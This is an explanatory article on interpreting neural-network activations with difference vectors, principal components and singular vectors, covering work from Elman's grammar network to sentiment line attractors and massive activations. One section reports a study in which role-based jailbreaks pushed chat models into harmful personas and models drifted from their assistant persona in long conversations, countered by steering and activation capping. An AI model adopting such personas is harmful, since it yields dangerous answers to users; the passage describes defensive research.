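# Activation differences, principal components and singular vectors as tools for interpreting neural networks

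## Activations as vectors and the matrix tools applied to them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but they are unlabeled, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Several of its standard tools come from linear algebra and are older than neural networks. The simplest is to subtract one list of numbers from another. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which many such lists vary most. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table of numbers into orthogonal directions ranked by strength. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds linear combinations of the columns of two tables that correlate most strongly. Researchers have applied such tools to neural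 networks since the late 1980s and still do. They also use sparse autoencoders, which drew much of the field's attention from 2023 on. These are small networks trained to rebuild each list of numbers from a few entries in a large set of learned directions.

### Layers, units and directions

A layer consists of units. In the basic design, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the training data specify only the inputs and the desired outputs. The learning procedure determines the values in between.

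Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word of simple English sentences. Each input word was a list of 26 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the input did not mark "dogs" as a noun or a plural. Any distinction between nouns and verbs that the network used had to arise in its hidden units. The 70 numbers those units output for one word in its sentence form an activation vector. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 70-dimensional space. Stacking the activation vectors for many inputs as rows gives an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit.

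A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) also write these vectors as matrices with one row per token. Here, an "input" is a token together with the text before it.

Elman argued that in a distributed representation, the dimensions that matter for the task are to some degree spread across units, so each unit carries part of several properties and each property involves several units. He therefore saw no guarantee that an activation matrix could be interpreted column by column, by asking what each unit responds to.

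There is a simple algebraic reason to expect this, at least in some layers. A network of two purely linear layers computes f(x) = xW₁W₂, and its hidden activations are xW₁. If we rotate those activations by an orthogonal matrix O and build the reverse rotation into the next layer, the output is xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which equals xW₁W₂. The network computes the same function although every hidden unit now holds a different mixture, so the individual units in such a layer have no special status. A non-linear function applied to each unit separately breaks this symmetry, because the rotation no longer cancels. Ferrando and colleagues expect single units to be meaningful more often after such a function, and they reserve the word "neuron" for those values. This is only a tendency, since Elman's network was non-linear and its dimensions of interest still cut across its units.

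So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space, and projecting an activation vector on it means taking the dot product of the two, which gives one number: a weighted sum over all the units. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. To compare two vectors by where they point, whatever their lengths, researchers use cosine similarity,

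cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

### From covariance to principal components

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, introduces PCA with a ball on a spring. The ball moves back and forth along a single line while three cameras film it from arbitrary angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers. Because the cameras weren't aligned with the spring, none of these numbers need be the ball's position on the line. PCA recovers the line from the recordings alone. The units of a hidden layer are much like the camera coordinates, in that no single unit need match a variable underlying the activations.

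The calculation starts with centring: subtract from every column of the activation matrix its own mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Call the centred matrix X and the number of its rows n. The covariance of two centred columns a and b is the average of their products, (1/n) Σ aᵢbᵢ. It is positive when the two units tend to rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls, and the covariance of a column with itself is that unit's variance. One matrix holds all the pairs:

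C = XᵀX / n.

(Most software divides by n − 1 instead, which rescales all the variances alike and leaves the directions as they are.)

The variance of the activations along a direction v is vᵀCv. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this number as large as possible. PC2 does the same among all directions at right angles to PC1, and so on until the dimensions run out. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive, the maximum satisfies

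Cv = λv,

which makes v an eigenvector of C, a vector that C stretches without turning, and λ the variance along it. The variances of all the components add up to the total variance of the units, so dividing λ by that total gives the component's share. The equation holds equally for −v, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, and two programs may return the same component pointing opposite ways. Jolliffe and Cadima would rather keep the name "principal component" for the projected values, but interpretability researchers commonly use it for the direction.

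In Jolliffe and Cadima's palaeontology example, nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth gave a PC1 with 78.8% of the variance and a PC2 with 16.7%. All nine weights in PC1 had the same sign, so they interpreted it as overall size. PC2 contrasted the three length measurements with the six for height and width, and they interpreted it as an aspect of shape. They could interpret the components this way because each column of the data was a named measurement. Hidden units don't come with names, so a researcher who wants to name a component of a hidden layer usually has to look at which inputs score high and low on it.

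SVD reaches the same place without forming C. It writes any matrix as a product

X = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of V are orthogonal directions in activation space, the columns of U are orthogonal lists with one entry per input, and Σ is zero except for the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. Put this into the formula for covariance. Because UᵀU is the identity matrix, U drops out:

C = XᵀX / n = VΣUᵀUΣVᵀ / n = V(Σ²/n)Vᵀ.

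The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of C, with variances σ²/n. PCA is the SVD of the centred activation matrix. Keeping the k largest singular values and setting the rest to zero gives the matrix of rank k closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) proved this for tables of test scores.

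An analysis of n inputs can yield at most n − 1 components with any variance, because centring removes one degree of freedom. A hundred sentences run through a layer of several thousand units therefore give at most 99. Jolliffe and Cadima also report that when there are far fewer inputs than variables, the sample's components may, in some circumstances, bear little resemblance to the population's.

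### Four words in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units and gives these activations for four words. The last two columns show the projections onto the principal components, which we calculate below.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | On PC1 | On PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2 | −1 |
| woman | −2.2 | −0.4 | −2 | 1 |
| king | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| queen | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |

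Both units vary with both royalty and gender. Unit 1 is higher for the royal words, but it also falls by 1.2 from man to woman and from king to queen. Unit 2 rises by 1.6 with each of those changes of gender and by 2.4 with each change of rank.

Both columns already have mean zero. Unit 1 has variance (1.00 + 4.84 + 4.84 + 1.00)/4 = 2.92, unit 2 has variance (4.00 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 4.00)/4 = 2.08, and their covariance is (2.00 + 0.88 + 0.88 + 2.00)/4 = 1.44. Multiply the covariance matrix by the direction (0.8, 0.6):

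2.92 × 0.8 + 1.44 × 0.6 = 3.2

1.44 × 0.8 + 2.08 × 0.6 = 2.4

The result (3.2, 2.4) is 4 times (0.8, 0.6), so this direction is an eigenvector with variance 4. The same check on (−0.6, 0.8) returns the vector unchanged, so its variance is 1. The total variance is 5, of which PC1 accounts for 80% and PC2 for 20%. The projections in the table show that PC1 separates the royal words from the others, while PC2 separates the female words from the male ones. The singular values of the matrix are 4 and 2, since 4²/4 = 4 and 2²/4 = 1.

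If we keep only PC1, man and woman both become (−1.6, −1.2), and king and queen both become (1.6, 1.2). The resulting matrix contains no information about gender, even though, by the Eckart-Young theorem, no other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original.

Subtraction needs none of this machinery. Woman minus man is (−1.2, 1.6), and so is queen minus king. The two difference vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, and

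king − man + woman = (2.2 + 1.0 − 2.2, 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4) = (1.0, 2.0),

which is queen exactly.

PCA separates the two properties in this example only because their variances differ. If the words instead scored −1 and 1 on royalty, as they do on gender, the four points would form a square. The covariance matrix would be the identity, so the variance would be 1 in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular axes would qualify as principal components. One such pair runs from man to queen and from woman to king, and each of these axes mixes royalty with gender. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the order of the singular values fixes the directions except where two values are equal. Two variances are rarely exactly equal in real activations, but when they are close, a small change in the choice of inputs can rotate the axes a lot. King − man + woman still gives queen in the square, because subtraction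 does not depend on how much the words vary.

Centring matters just as much. If we add 10 to unit 1 for all four words, the differences between words stay the same, and PCA gives the same components as before. But SVD without centring now returns (1.00, 0.01) as its strongest direction, which describes the average word and almost nothing about how the words differ. Jolliffe and Cadima complain that some fields use the name SVD only for this uncentred version, so it is worth checking whether a paper's data were centred.

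### Three uses, and how they differ from a trained probe

Researchers use these tools to describe a layer without labels, to isolate a property they can already name, and to compare two layers. A common alternative is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on labeled activations to predict a property. A probe computes w · a + b for an activation vector a, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

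PCA and SVD are suited to describing a layer. The researcher supplies only activations and gets back directions ranked by variance, which may include one that nobody had thought to look for. A probe, by contrast, finds only the property in its labels. But PCA ranks directions by variance whether or not variance is what matters. Shlens lists the assumption that large variances mark important structure as one of those behind PCA, along with linearity and orthogonal components, and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect. A probe trained on gender labels would easily detect gender whether it accounted for 20% of the variance or 1%.

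To isolate a named property, researchers run inputs that contrast in it and subtract their activations. Two inputs give a difference vector, and two groups give a difference of means. In the example, the mean of king and queen minus the mean of man and woman is (3.2, 2.4), which lies along the royalty direction. This method uses labels only to sort the inputs into groups, and it has no prediction error to minimise. A probe for gender, by contrast, could return any direction within about 27 degrees of the gender axis, because all of them separate the four words without a mistake, and its training procedure determines which one it returns. The difference of means is simpler, but it requires inputs that match in everything except the property. If king is the only male word and woman the only female one, woman minus king is (−4.4, −0.8), a step of 4 along royalty and only 2 along gender.

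Comparing layers from two networks unit by unit can mislead, because unit 5 of one network has no particular relation to unit 5 of another. For example, a second layer whose two units output the last two columns of the table holds the same information as the first layer, but matching the units in order gives correlations of only 0.94 and 0.55. CCA finds two perfect correlations because it can combine the units in each layer before correlating them. Like a probe, CCA fits weights to the data, but it uses the other layer's activations in place of labels.

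### From 1988 to 2023

In 1988 researchers at Bellcore presented latent semantic analysis, which applies SVD to a table of word counts in documents. Work on hidden units began at about the same time, and Elman lists cluster analyses of them from 1987 onwards and his own first use of principal components in 1989. In 2013 king − man + woman became the standard demonstration for word vectors that a network had learned from text. SVCCA, which discards weak directions with SVD and then runs CCA between two layers, followed in 2017. By 2023 several groups were adding difference vectors to the activations of running language models to change their output. That year others trained sparse autoencoders on such activations. Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning meant for layers that store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

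## Principal components of hidden units

To describe a layer with PCA, a researcher runs a set of inputs through a trained network with its weights frozen, records and centres the layer's activation vectors, and computes their principal components. To interpret the components, the researcher usually plots the inputs' projections on one or two of them and looks for inputs that lie far apart. If sentences with singular subjects fall at one end of a component and sentences with plural subjects at the other, and the sentences differ in nothing else, the component represents grammatical number, at least for those inputs.

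Researchers can compute principal components from one set of inputs and label them using another. Elman computed his from the hidden activations for the large training set, so they reflect what the network normally does. He then labeled them using small groups of sentences that differed in one grammatical property, which show what changes when that property changes.

### From clusters to trajectories

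Elman's network was a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it copies its hidden activations into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer together with the next word. The hidden activations can therefore depend on the whole sentence so far.

Earlier analyses of such networks used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar activation vectors into small groups and then joins those into larger ones until they form a single tree. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, applied it to a network that had three hidden units and predicted the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and following the arrows from start to end spells a permitted string. The trained network accepted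 every permitted string among 70,000 random ones and rejected all the others. The cluster tree grouped its activation vectors by grammar node, although the inputs contained only letters. Within each node's group, the vectors formed smaller groups according to the letters that had led there.

A tree like this shows which vectors are close together, but not in which direction they differ. For the four words in the previous section, clustering would pair man with woman and king with queen, but would not show that the step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen. Elman similarly complained that clustering gives only an indirect picture of the activation space. He also objected that it plays down movement. Each word takes the network from one hidden state to another, and he thought much of what the network had learned about grammar lay in which moves were possible. With PCA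 he could draw a sentence as a path, or trajectory, through the activation space.

### A grammar in 70 hidden units

The network's lexicon had 23 items: nouns, verbs, the relative pronoun "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects. Some verbs (chase, feed) required a direct object, some (see, hear) allowed one, and some (walk, live) could not take one. Relative clauses could contain further relative clauses, so a verb could be far from its subject.

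The network was trained in four phases, each consisting of five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase contained only simple sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses then rose to 25%, 50% and finally 75%. Elman introduced this schedule after networks trained on the full mixture from the beginning failed to learn the task in pilot runs.

Several words can usually follow the start of a sentence, so no network can predict the next one with certainty. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs on new sentences with the actual probabilities of each word in its context, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.852. The network also handled constructions in which the nearest words are a poor guide. "Chases" normally needs an object straight after it, but after "boys who Mary chases" the network predicted the main clause's verb, because "boys" is already the object of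 "chases".

To find out how the network kept track of number, Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The paths of the two sentences separated along PC2 at the first noun and stayed apart throughout "who boys chase". The network receives the same input in both sentences during those three words, so the gap has to come from what it retained about the first noun. The paths came together again at the main verb, after which the first noun's number no longer matters in this grammar. In the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths differed only at the first word.

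In the plane of PC1 and PC3, the verbs in "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" lay at systematically different positions according to their type. Subject nouns fell in one region of this plane and object nouns in another, although every noun was "boy". PC4 separated nouns from verbs regardless of their role.

Relative clauses were visible in the plane of PC1 and PC11. The path for "boy chases boy" started with the subject at the lower left, moved up and further left for the verb, and ended with the object near the upper middle. A relative clause traced the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and close to the noun it modified. A relative clause inside another was shifted again, so the position of the path indicated the depth of embedding. This coding degraded after about three levels. The degradation affected performance more in sentences with a clause in the middle, where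 the network has to use information about an earlier subject, than in sentences like "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where it can lose information about the earlier clauses without making errors. The network still represented those clauses differently, much as the network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues retained the path to each node.

One of these axes was the eleventh component, so a researcher who kept only the three or four largest components would have found number and verb type but missed this picture of embedding.

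Looking further down the list has a risk, though, because seventy components give 2,415 pairs to plot, and some pair is likely to show a neat pattern by accident. Elman had some protection against this, because the displaced copies appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form, and most of his test sentences for embedding were new to the network. But he didn't test whether the network uses PC2 to choose the verb. He could have done so by moving the activations along PC2 in the middle of a sentence and checking whether the network then predicted a verb of the other number. His plots show only that PC2 varies with number.

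Elman also pointed out that PCA is linear, while the next layer may combine the components non-linearly. Even a correct description of each component may therefore leave out part of the computation.

### Including the outgoing weights

Hidden activations alone also leave out what the network does with them. A unit may vary a great deal and still have almost no effect because its outgoing weight is tiny. Sanger (1989) proposed contribution analysis, which replaces each activation with its contribution to an output:

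contribution = activation of the sending unit × weight to the output unit × sign of the correct output.

Sanger applied PCA to tables of hidden units' contributions to the output in a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. A contribution is positive if it pushes the output towards the correct answer and negative if it pushes the output away from it.

*Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1993) uses contributions for another reason. Its networks were trained with cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time, each on its own layer, and connects every unit directly to all later ones. The inputs therefore also connect directly to the output. These direct connections determine much of the output, and an analysis of the hidden units misses them. Shultz and Elman made a table of contributions with one row per input pattern and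 one column per weight into an output unit, whether from a hidden unit or an input, and ran PCA on it.

They used the correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix after dividing every column by its standard deviation. A year later, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994), in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, argued that this throws away the weights. The algebra is short if we leave out the sign of the correct output, as they did. A contribution wa, with a fixed weight w and a varying activation a, has variance

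Var(wa) = w² Var(a).

If two units have activations of variance 1 and weights of 10 and 0.1, their contributions have variances of 100 and 0.01, so the covariance matrix reflects their different influence on the output. To get the correlation matrix, each contribution is divided by its standard deviation, which makes both variances 1 again. The correlation between w₁a₁ and w₂a₂ is the same as that between a₁ and a₂, except that its sign may change. So PCA of the correlation matrix ignores the size of the weights, although the activations were multiplied by the weights to account for it.

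Leaving out the sign of the correct output solved a problem with the two-spirals task, in which a network decides which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other. The trained networks were symmetrical too, and the component scores for the two points were equal and opposite. The correct outputs for the two points also have opposite signs, so multiplying by them makes the contributions identical and hides the difference between the spirals. Shultz and colleagues also pointed out that a network has no access to the correct answer while it computes its output.

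The table gives their results using the covariance matrix for one network on each of three tasks. In the first, a continuous version of "exclusive or", the network had to give a positive output if exactly one of two coordinates was high. In the arithmetic task, it added or multiplied two integers and compared the result with a third. Two more networks on each task gave similar results.

| Task | Component | Share of variance | What varies along it |
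|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 1 | 44.3% | positive or negative answer |
| | 2 | 26.1% | x coordinate |
| | 3 | 25.6% | y coordinate |
| Arithmetic comparison | 1 | 51.1% | "greater than" or "less than" |
| | 2 | 20.2% | addition or multiplication |
| | 3 | 10.6% | first integer |
| | 4 | 7.0% | second integer |
| Two spirals | 1 | 40.7% | x coordinate |
| | 2 and 4 together | 30.5% | which spiral |
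| | 6 | 6.4% | y coordinate |

(Before naming the components, Shultz and colleagues applied a varimax rotation, which turns the axes so that each depends strongly on a few columns and weakly on the rest. The rotated axes are easier to interpret, but they are no longer the directions of greatest remaining variance.)

The two-spirals problem is the strongest case for using the covariance matrix. The networks had learned to classify every training point, so the contributions had to contain the distinction between the spirals, but none of the earlier analyses with correlation matrices had found it. With the covariance matrix, components 2 and 4 separated all but 22 of the 194 points. However, the component with the most variance followed one of the input coordinates, and separating the remaining points required other components.

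If the components are computed from the covariance matrix, units with very large values can dominate them, and some units in transformers have extremely large values.

Shultz and Elman also suggested testing a component that depends mainly on one hidden unit by deleting that unit, which should damage whatever function the component appears to serve. Neither they nor Shultz and colleagues ran this test, so contribution analysis in these papers still relied on interpreting plots, although the plots now took account of the outgoing weights.

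### A line of stable states

Later work on recurrent networks combined PCA with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a state changes from one step to the next. Sussillo and Barak (2013) developed a procedure for finding states where a trained recurrent network stops changing. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative.

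They trained four types of recurrent network on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what it keeps, trained on the Yelp reviews. They collected its hidden states after every word of 1,000 test reviews and ran PCA on all of them. The top two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained network, the variance for the same reviews was spread over many more dimensions, so the concentration came from training and not just from the text.

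In the plane of the first two components, the hidden state starts each review near the centre. Words like "amazing" push it towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a line attractor, a line of resting states to which nearby states return. Such a line can store a running total, because each informative word moves the state along the line and the state stays there until the next one.

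To test this they looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. If F is the update that turns one hidden state and one input into the next hidden state, a fixed point satisfies h = F(h, 0). They started from many states that the network had visited and adjusted h to minimise

q = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N,

where N is the number of hidden units. This gave about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸. The search took place in the full activation space and made no use of the principal components. Nevertheless, the points lay along a curve in the plane of the top components, and the curve ran in the direction of the readout weights, which turn the final hidden state into a prediction. A non-linear method applied in the full space put the points in much the same order along the curve, which goes some way towards answering Elman's worry about linearity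 in this case.

The next question was how long a position on the curve lasts. Close to a fixed point, a matrix approximates the network's update. Each eigenvalue λ of that matrix gives the factor by which a small displacement along one pattern of units, called a mode, grows or shrinks with every word. After k words the factor is λᵏ, so a value near 1 means a long memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted the eigenvalues into time constants,

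τ = |1 / log|λ||,

which is the number of words after which a shrinking displacement has fallen to about 37% of its size. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length the slowest mode would keep about 84% of an initial push, but a mode with a time constant of 100 would keep only about 17%. The slowest mode also pointed along the curve of fixed points, as it should if the network uses the curve to add up evidence.

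This is much stronger evidence than a plot of components. The authors also started the network from random states that had occurred during the test and let it run without input, and it came to rest within a few steps. This intervention on the inputs confirmed that the states stay close to the curve. The link to sentiment hardly needs an intervention, because the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the final hidden state and the curve runs along the weights, so moving the state along the curve must change the prediction. The 90% figure is weaker evidence of how much the dimensions outside the top components matter. Testing that would require removing them and measuring the loss in accuracy.

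There is some reason to think that a recurrent network's faster-fading modes matter. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a network trained on an artificial sentiment task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network kept a running total of sentiment along a line attractor, with one mode whose eigenvalue was close to 1. It also had faster-fading modes linked to the two modifiers, since a modifier should affect only nearby words. An account that covered only the running total would leave out how the network handles "not good".

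The line also depends on the task having two answers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises later work showing that with N categories, the resting states form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. PCA works well on these networks largely because the task requires them to keep one or a few running totals, which account for most of the change in the hidden state. Elman's network had to track number, verb type, role and depth at once, and its components were harder to interpret.

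### Personas in a language model

A large language model has to represent far more than that. The main principal components of its activations on ordinary text might well reflect topic, style or position. Averaging the activations before PCA can remove some of this variation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the characters that chat models can play, including the helpful assistant they normally present.

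The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five prompts that told the model to play it, and each prompt was paired with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged how fully each answer was in character. For every role with enough suitable answers, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of those answers. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. They then ran PCA on the 377 to 463 vectors from each model.

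It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These figures describe variance between role averages, so they shouldn't be compared with the 90% for the sentiment network, which was calculated from all the individual hidden states. On 18,777 assistant responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

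They named each component by looking at which role vectors pointed most nearly along it and which pointed most nearly the opposite way. PC1 ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It was very similar across models, with the roles' cosine similarities to PC1 correlating at more than 0.92 between any two of them. The later components matched less closely. PC2 had a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, where it contrasted collective beings such as swarms and hives with individuals such as teenagers. In Gemma it seemed to contrast informal roles with systematic ones. For PC3 the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's PC3 was almost unrelated to either. The paper puts question marks after its names for PC3.

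They then projected the activations of each model in its default state, with no role to play. On PC1, the default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range of roles. On the rest of the top ten components, it was at least 27% from either edge. So the largest difference among the roles seemed to be how much they resembled the assistant. That finding depends partly on the list of roles. If all 275 had been office jobs, with no ghosts at one end, PC1 might have captured a different contrast.

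Unlike Elman, Lu and colleagues could test their interpretation by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. For most of these tests they used a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which can be defined without PCA as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the full role-play vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models, so the angle between them was less than 45 degrees. This is much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

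Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama's and Gemma's writing theatrical and mystical. The researchers also tried 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful answers out of a model, in this case by giving it a harmful role. These succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering, and significantly less often with steering towards the assistant.

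Steering with PC1 instead had largely the same effects, which is good evidence that PC1 influences behavior in these models and doesn't only separate the roles on a plot. The drift that the Assistant Axis had shown in simulated conversations also appeared along PC1. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

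PC1 did less well at a finer intervention. Activation capping changes an activation vector h only when its projection on a direction v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula changes nothing. With the Assistant Axis as v, and with caps on 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. With PC1 as v, capping prevented fewer harmful answers in both models. The PC1 runs used faster software that lowered the test scores by 2 to 3%, so the comparison is imperfect, but the researchers also judged PC1 the weaker choice.

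Lu and colleagues repeated the role analysis on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, but PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. The default assistant no longer lay at one end, and using this PC1 to steer the base model, the version before assistant training, gave ambiguous results. They therefore recommend the difference of means for repeating the work on a new model. The difference of means contrasts the assistant with the other roles by definition, whereas the component with the most variance may reflect something else.

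## When principal components mislead

The largest difference among the inputs determines PC1. In many language models, the largest difference among the tokens of an ordinary text is between the first token and nearly all the others.

### A few enormous values

Suppose we add a third unit to the two-unit layer that represented king, queen, man and woman, and run 100 tokens through it. The third unit outputs 100 for one token and 0 for the other 99. Its mean is 1, so its variance is

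(1 × 99² + 99 × 1²) / 100 = 99.

The first two units have a total variance of 5. If the third unit, with a variance of 99, is uncorrelated with them, PC1 consists of that unit alone and accounts for 99/104, or 95%, of the variance. Royalty and gender, which previously accounted for all the variance, share the remaining 5%.

Real transformers contain such values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran short sentences through Meta's LLaMA2-7B and found up to four values per sentence that were far larger than the rest, the largest about 10,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations always occur in the same two units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. In some other models, they also occur at words with little meaning of their own,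 such as "and" and "of".

A unit with the value a at a fraction p of the tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of p(1 − p)a². The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, so even if it occurred only once in a text of 4,096 tokens, it would give its unit a variance of about 1,600. The roughly 4,000 other units would together have the same variance if each had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The ordinary values that Sun and colleagues sampled had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

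The model needs these values to be present, but it hardly needs them to vary. When Sun and colleagues set the four in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the four to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The values are nearly the same for every text, so they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues found that the values draw attention, the mechanism by which transformers move information between tokens, towards the tokens where they occur. The values appear abruptly, within a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to one number in the input to that layer, which sets off the massive activations when it is large enough (or, in some models, small enough).

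Other units have large values at most tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied how such units affect cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per unit, so each unit's contribution can be calculated. In two late layers of the transformer XLNet, a single unit out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Its mean was 180 in the final layer, while the other units averaged close to zero. Centring would remove the mean but not the variance, which Timkey and van Schijndel found was also unusually high in such units. In the eleventh layer of BERT, another transformer, similarities computed without one such unit explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities. But the units that dominated similarity were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most when set to zero one at a time.

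The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token before running PCA. Delisle and Tan found that this cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, PC1's share was still 99.7%, so checking where the large values occur is still useful. Lu and colleagues averaged only over the words of the model's answers, which kept the first token of the prompt out of their role vectors.

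Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising made cosine similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity. For PCA, it is equivalent to using the correlation matrix. In our layer of three units, royalty is again the first component, with 53% of the variance, but the outlier still accounts for 33% and gender for only 14%. Leaving out the one odd token would have removed the outlier component. Standardising also gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as any other, and Shultz and colleagues had raised a similar objection.

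A third remedy is to remove the top components. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, did this to word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned for each word from a large body of text. They subtracted the mean vector and then deleted the first few components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. The usual practice is to keep the top components and discard the weak ones, but here the top two mostly reflected how common a word was. They scored each set of vectors by how well its cosine similarities matched human ratings, and 13 of 14 scores improved. On a test of rare words, the rank correlation for one set rose from 0.46 to 0.52. The one score that got worse fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

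Deleting top components without looking at them would be a mistake, though, because some carry meaning, like PC2 in Elman's network and PC1 in the persona study. Some researchers may also want to study word frequency itself.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce an impressive picture from a simple pattern of similarity. For example, a layer might have twelve units, each of which responds to two neighbouring months. Unit 1 responds to December and January, unit 2 to January and February, and so on round the year. If every response is 0.71 (1/√2), each month's activation vector has length 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.5 with the vectors for the months on either side, because they share one active unit, and 0 with the rest.

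The months' positions on the principal components are the columns of UΣ in the SVD of the centred activation matrix. Since XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, the columns of U are eigenvectors of the table of dot products between months. Before centring, every row of this table is the row above it shifted by one place: a 1, with a 0.5 on each side and zeros elsewhere. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. To check, give month j the value cos(θj). Multiplying by the table leaves the value for each month and adds half of each neighbour's:

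cos(θj) + ½ cos(θ(j − 1)) + ½ cos(θ(j + 1)) = (1 + cos θ) cos(θj).

The wave keeps its shape and is multiplied by 1 + cos θ. It must also complete a whole number of cycles in the year, so θ has to be a multiple of 30 degrees. The wave with θ = 0 gives every month the same value, and centring removes it. The next wave has one cycle per year and comes as a cosine and a sine, each with an eigenvalue of 1.87. These two are PC1 and PC2, and together they account for 37% of the variance left after centring. Plotting PC1 against PC2 puts the twelve months on a perfect circle in calendar order.

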